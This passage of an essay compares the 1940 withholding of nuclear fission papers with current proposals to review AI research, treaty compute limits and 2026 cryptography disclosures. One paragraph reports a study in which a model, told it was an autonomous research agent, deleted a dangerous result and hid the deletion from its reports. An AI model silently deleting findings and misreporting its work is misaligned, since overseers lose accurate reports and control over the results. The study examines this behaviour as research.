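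Even with Fermi's value for carbon's neutron absorption, Germany would have needed hundreds of tons of graphite and a government willing to give it priority. In December 1941 the Army decided to cut the project's funding and give up control of it, because it no longer expected results in time for the war. Heisenberg had also calculated in February 1940 that pure carbon with an absorption cross section of 3 millibarns would not be sufficient, although arranging the uranium in plates might help, so he needed Szilard's lattice as well as Fermi's value. Keeping that value secret probably prevented only a small chance of a German graphite reactor.

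Ord writes that Soviet physicists worked out how good a moderator graphite is and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940. If so, German physicists overlooked the right answer in the leading American journal, which would further weaken Weart's argument. But Ord gives no source, and JF Ptak Science Books describes the best-known Soviet paper in that year's volumes as a letter by G. N. Flerov and K. A. Petrzhak on spontaneous fission, in which uranium splits without a neutron hitting it. Bothe and Jensen compared their result with a Danish measurement of 1937 and mentioned no Soviet one. Weart, citing a Soviet article of 1941, writes that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. Ord's claim should carry no weight until somebody identifies the paper he means.

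### Turner's letter and the neptunium leak

In late May 1940 Turner sent Szilard a copy of "Atomic Energy from U238", a letter he had written to the *Physical Review*. Turner pointed out that uranium-238 in a reactor would capture neutrons and turn in a few steps into a new element, which he predicted would undergo fission. The element was plutonium. Because it differs chemically from uranium, it is far easier to separate out than uranium-235. Turner considered the idea wild speculation and did not realize that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

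Weart thinks Turner's letter could have given the Germans an essential clue. According to Ord, however, they had the idea themselves by July 1940. The letter could hardly have appeared before mid-June, and copies would have taken time to reach Berlin in wartime, so withholding it gained a few weeks at most. Germany also could not do much with the idea. Its physicists later isolated neptunium and searched for plutonium, but their neutron sources were too weak, and they never had a working reactor to make plutonium in.

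The delay was longer elsewhere. British physicists worked out the theory in early 1941, and Soviet physicists learned of plutonium only in 1943, from spies in the United States. Secrecy may have kept the idea from the Soviet Union for nearly three years, although the Soviet programme had very little uranium and the German invasion had made it a low priority.

The Soviet response to the neptunium letter suggests that the Soviets might have missed the significance of Turner's too. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley had produced neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step of the process Turner had predicted, but they did not connect it with the fission problem. The *Physical Review* printed their letter on 15 June 1940, and other physicists protested. According to Ord, Soviet physicists did not read it for its bearing on a bomb until 1943, after they had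 learned through espionage why plutonium mattered.

It is less clear whether German readers noticed the letter. Ord believes that countries which had not yet made the discovery overlooked the letter. But the Germans had the idea of plutonium within weeks of the letter's publication, and he offers no evidence that they reached it independently. If they had seen the letter, the leak undid most of what Turner's silence had gained. The Germans do not seem to have treated neptunium as a great secret, since they published their own discovery of it in *Die Naturwissenschaften* in 1942.

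### What silence gave away, and what it cost

Readers can also learn something when a journal suddenly stops printing papers on a subject. Ord, citing the historian Richard Rhodes, writes that in 1940 the Soviets realized the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. The date is doubtful, since Breit began writing to editors only in June 1940, the neptunium letter came out that month, and Flerov and Petrzhak's letter appeared in the journal's next volume. In the usual account, Flerov noticed the silence early in 1942, when he looked for replies to that letter and found none. He then wrote to Stalin. The later date also fits Ord's statement that the Soviets enlarged their programme in 1942.

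By then official secrecy and war work had removed fission research from the journals, so the inference would have been possible without Breit's subcommittee. The Soviets learned from it that the Americans took a bomb seriously, but not how to build one. Spies supplied the technical information, including the fact that a reactor could run on natural uranium, and the review of journal papers did not affect their work.

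German physicists seem to have drawn no such conclusion. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), a post by the historian Alex Wellerstein on the blog Restricted Data, quotes conversations among German physicists captured by the Allies. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker recalled a 1940 letter from an acquaintance who said he was separating isotopes with General Electric. No journal editor could have prevented that letter. Wellerstein takes such vague memories as a sign that the Germans had no specific intelligence.

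The withholding also kept information from friendly countries. The French physicists who fled to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them, regarding carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart includes them among the groups whose work Anderson and Fermi's result could have redirected. Ord adds that the British had measured graphite incorrectly, an error the Americans later corrected. None of these histories estimates how much time Britain lost. The loss may have been small, because the British never had industrial capacity to spare for a large reactor programme during the war.

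British secrecy, in turn, kept useful findings from the Americans. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of uranium-235, and they sent their memorandum to the government instead of a journal. A British committee later forwarded its own favourable report to Washington, where Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. American physicists did not seriously consider a bomb using fast neutrons until the British told them about it, two years into their work. They would have learned of it sooner through open publication, but so would the Germans. The delays that Quist attributes to secrecy within the Manhattan Project came from the Army's later compartmentalization rules.

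Some authors waited longer than they had expected. Szilard's reactor paper was still unpublished in August 1946, when the Army asked him to hold it for the time being and mentioned objections from the Patent Office that he did not understand.

### Two verdicts

Weart concluded in 1976 that self-censorship is difficult but possible when the circumstances are deadly enough, and that doing it late "may be far better than never". His argument that it had an effect rests mainly on graphite, and he wrote before Park and colleagues had examined the German material in detail. They have weakened his argument considerably, although they cannot show what German officials would have done with an encouraging American result in the summer of 1940.

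Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, is more doubtful. According to MIRI's *New report*, which announced her 2015 study, she concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events might have gone. She adds that this may not have made much difference, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The announcement also states that the secrecy effort largely ended when Joliot refused to cooperate, which is wrong, since every withheld paper discussed here dates from the year after his refusal. But her judgement of the effect on Germany fits the evidence better than Weart's. Germany had the idea of plutonium by July 1940 and knew by 1942 that Bothe's graphite contained boron, but neither discovery brought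 it close to a bomb.

Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilard's campaign mattered mainly because it made American physicists think concretely about secrecy and created their first serious system for reviewing publications on security grounds. The government's wartime secrecy grew out of that system. Those who set it up expected it to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

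## The 1940 scheme as a precedent for AI research

Writers on AI have paid more attention to Szilard's campaign than to Breit's subcommittee. The reviews of AI research they now discuss would have a legal basis, whereas Breit's relied only on the consent of editors and authors.

### Szilard's campaign in writing on AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI policy from nuclear history. Its summary of their conclusions about early secrecy covers three studies and does not mention Breit. Grace's 2015 study comes closest to Breit's scheme, because it suggests that Szilard's efforts probably contributed to later censorship mechanisms.

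Ord describes Szilard's approaches to Fermi and Joliot and concludes that nobody could contain the news once the French had published. He draws his lesson for AI from a later period, when Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He argues that even a project guarded as closely as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, would leak its key ideas, so rivals would stay close behind. A leading AI developer would then have little time for safety research at the end, so Ord rejects plans that postpone it until powerful AI is near. His inference from espionage is reasonable, but it has little bearing on journal review, which could not have stopped spies.

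The third study, by Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), is about the failed postwar plans for international control of atomic energy. They argue that secrecy can badly damage an organization's deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires.

In their legal analysis *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe the withholding of papers and credit Szilard with leading it. They quote a talk by Fermi, printed in 1955, in which he said that physicists, not generals or security officers, had started the secrecy and that Szilard was mostly responsible. Their history is imprecise in places. They write that scientists feared a Nazi atomic weapon in the decades before the war, but Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission only nine months before it began. They also repeat Quist's argument about graphite, which the German reports have since weakened. Their legal model is the Atomic Energy Act, which replaced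 the voluntary arrangement with a compulsory one.

### Proposals to review AI research

Mark and Scher examine a scheme in which the government could classify AI research, and researchers could publish it only after officials declassified it. American courts would probably treat this as a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment's protection of free speech to cover academic AI research, and probably company research too, though less strongly. Breit never faced this obstacle, because the First Amendment restrains the government and he was acting for a private body. A private, voluntary committee could also avoid it today, but could not force authors to cooperate.

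Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI (2025) made a more ambitious proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require developers to get approval for anything above 10²².

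These limits would not hold for long if research continued, because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. The drafters use an estimate that the number falls threefold each year. A model that takes C₀ operations to train today would take

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ

after t years. With C₀ at 10²⁴, the banned level, C(t) falls to 10²² in about 4.2 years, and a developer could then train an equally capable model without asking anyone. A single discovery can also produce a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations about sevenfold on its own. Scher and colleagues therefore want a legal ban on research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

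*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether researchers are obeying such a ban. Two of them resemble the 1940 procedure. In pre-registration, companies and researchers working close to the banned area would submit their plans before starting. In prepublication review, they would submit their results before making them public. "Verification authorities", such as a technical body with staff from several signatory countries, would review the submissions and might use automated classifiers to save time. Scher does not mention Breit, but he cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 as precedents for prepublication review. The 1951 act lets the government block publication of patent applications.

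| Scheme | What the reviewers decide | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Breit's subcommittee, 1940 | Whether a finished paper would help an enemy | Agreement of editors and authors |
| Classification, as Mark and Scher describe it | Whether the public may see a finding | Statute, if the courts uphold it |
| Pre-registration, as Scher describes it | Whether planned research is allowed | Treaty and national law |
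| Prepublication review, as Scher describes it | Whether completed research was allowed | Treaty and national law |

Breit's committee reviewed lawful work, and an author lost only time by submitting it. Under Scher's scheme, a paper could be evidence of an offence, and he suggests that penalties might include prison. Someone who had knowingly broken the ban would be unlikely to submit the results. Scher accepts that pre-registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, and he relies on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find deliberate ones. He guesses informally that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors would obey the law.

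### How the conditions compare

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Hatz had already answered such critics by arguing that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ greatly, because it can show that a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. Breit's scheme depended on several conditions that his successors could not count on.

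In 1940 nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office. AI researchers now post their papers on preprint servers, which are public archives that do not require peer review, and companies publish on their own websites. An author turned away by one site could post the paper on another the same day. Scher notes that computer scientists sometimes work semi-publicly, for instance in public code repositories, so some research is visible before there is a finished paper to withhold. Anyone organizing a similar scheme today would have to approach employers instead of editors. That might be easier than it sounds, since a few companies do much of the most advanced work and can decide what their staff publish.

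The number of researchers is a harder problem. Breit's six-member committee knew most of the people who could do serious fission experiments, which required radium or a large machine. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI, although his range runs from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whether one counts every software engineer. Not all of them need expensive equipment. Scher cites a finding by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, that developers worked out about half of the innovations in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip, can supply. Eight of these chips cost roughly $250,000 at 2025 prices, which a university department could afford. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at full scale takes far more computing power. Reviewers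 might therefore know who could confirm an important idea without knowing who was likely to come up with it.

Reviewers of AI research would also find it harder to recognize a dangerous paper. Scher calls the later effects of research inherently difficult to predict. Physicists had the same difficulty in 1940, when McMillan and Abelson published on neptunium without connecting it to fission. But Breit's committee at least knew which subject to watch, whereas a more efficient way to train AI models may be equally useful for a translation service and for a system that its developers cannot control.

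American physicists had a common enemy in the war, and they lost little by staying silent because their colleagues in Britain, France and Germany had already stopped publishing. AI companies compete with one another as well as with foreign firms, and a company or country that holds back has no assurance that others will. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their proposed treaty is meant to meet the condition that Joliot set in 1939, that every capable laboratory must take part. This creates a difficulty that Breit did not have, because his reviewers were all on one side, whereas a joint body might show unpublished American research to Chinese officials and Chinese research to Americans.

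Withholding a paper also protects less now than it did in 1940. Columbia's value for carbon was useful in practice only to someone who could obtain tons of pure graphite and uranium. An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable chips. Reviewing papers would not prevent such copying, and Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. American law may make weights easier to restrict than ideas, since Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. A withheld result is also less secure if the model that found it is on sale, because a customer may be able to use the model to find it again.

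AI models may now be among the researchers who have to decide whether to withhold a result. *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) opens with Szilard's secret patent and tests what AI models do with a dangerous discovery. The researchers told each model that it was an autonomous research agent, that it had verified a result no human could find in a lifetime, and that its reports often leaked to the military. One such result was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports, and in 57 per cent of the runs it deleted the result without reporting the deletion. Three newer models rarely deleted anything and always reported it when they did. The scenario was artificial, and the warning about leaks may have encouraged secrecy. Still, deleting a result prevents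 it from being published later, whereas Tate kept a copy of each withheld paper that he could print after the war.

The dated manuscript mattered because a physicist's reward was mainly credit. An AI company also wants revenue, which a dated manuscript does not bring in. However, it can profit from an unpublished method by building it into a product, so it may lose very little by withholding the paper and a great deal by withholding the model. Its employees, like Anderson with his thesis, may still need publications to get their next job.

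Breit let fission researchers he trusted read the papers he withheld, so that their work could continue. AI firms often keep their methods from one another for commercial reasons. Scher sees some benefit in this, because it limits outsiders to what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the leading firms, though he adds that small pieces of knowledge are hard to secure. But commercial secrecy covers whatever is profitable, whether or not it is dangerous. If one firm discovers a hazard and tells nobody, another can publish the same result without knowing the reason to withhold it.

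### The case for openness

Secrecy also keeps out people who might find mistakes. Bothe, for instance, apparently never saw Hanle's report on the boron in his graphite. AI has made outside checking more important in some fields, because models produce results faster than experts can assess them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented two new attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other targeted a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

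The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explained that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. A subtle improvement like the AES result is much harder to verify. Even a computer-checked proof may need a human expert to confirm that it proves the right theorem. Green nevertheless welcomed the new ability. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that there could hardly be a better time for it, because the world is already replacing its older encryption and can test the candidate replacements before relying on them.

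Safety research needs similar checks. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting their ban once alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had years of successes behind it. Researchers can hardly build such a record without testing one another's methods, and a broad review could slow them down. Scher warns that governments might use these powers to suppress legitimate research. He and his colleagues say they would restrict only work that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification, but they admit that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI.

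The case for publishing depends largely on whether it helps defenders sooner than attackers. Users can replace a broken cipher, so publishing a weakness may leave everyone safer within a few years. Publishing the figure for carbon's neutron absorption in 1940 would have given nobody a defence against a German reactor. Scher and colleagues think some uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, are more like the reactor case. Even where defences would eventually catch up, they expect a dangerous period first. If they are right, publication is easiest to justify for fixable flaws and hardest to justify for general methods of making AI more powerful.

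### Cryptography research in December 2026

A recent case in cryptography is closer to the 1940 scheme than any of the proposals. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new standards the government recommends.

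Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered work on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government (Reuters, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Anthropic had reportedly been holding back since October and Google since November. None of the companies announced a pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request but considers it unclear whether every company complied. He adds that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

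It is hard to tell how voluntary this was. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results. But VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models, and likens this to a secret regulatory regime. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its products has a strong reason to agree to a request. In 1940 Briggs could ask Szilard and Tate to delay a paper, but he had no comparable power over the *Physical Review*.

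The companies sorted their results much as Breit's committee did, although they do not make the comparison themselves. Anthropic published the attacks on HAWK and simplified AES, and on 30 November it published further work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new standards. It withheld the weaknesses in cryptography already in use. Unlike the physicists, the companies and the government had to disclose that a secret existed, because users would not replace their encryption without a reason. Rivals therefore know there is something to find and can infer that it lies in the older methods.

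The NSA's reported pause goes further than anything Breit asked for. Fermi and Anderson kept measuring neutron absorption while their results stayed out of print. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) makes the same distinction between withholding a discovery and slowing discovery itself. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies. But she argues that cryptography owes its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. By her reasoning, Breit's scheme would be acceptable but the NSA's pause would not. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

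The best argument for the pause is that spies can steal unpublished results, as they did from the Manhattan Project. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories kept working at their usual pace, the pause has already cut that lead by more than half. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

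The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to the same sources. People in the AI industry might need security clearances to work on sensitive cryptography, and the agency might see any significant finding first. These rules would resemble the official ones that the NDRC began to adopt in August 1940, within weeks of Breit's first letters to editors. One source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

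Neither company has said when it will publish its methods. Both expect to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Secrecy will matter less as other users do the same, but encrypted messages that an adversary has already copied will still be open to attack.
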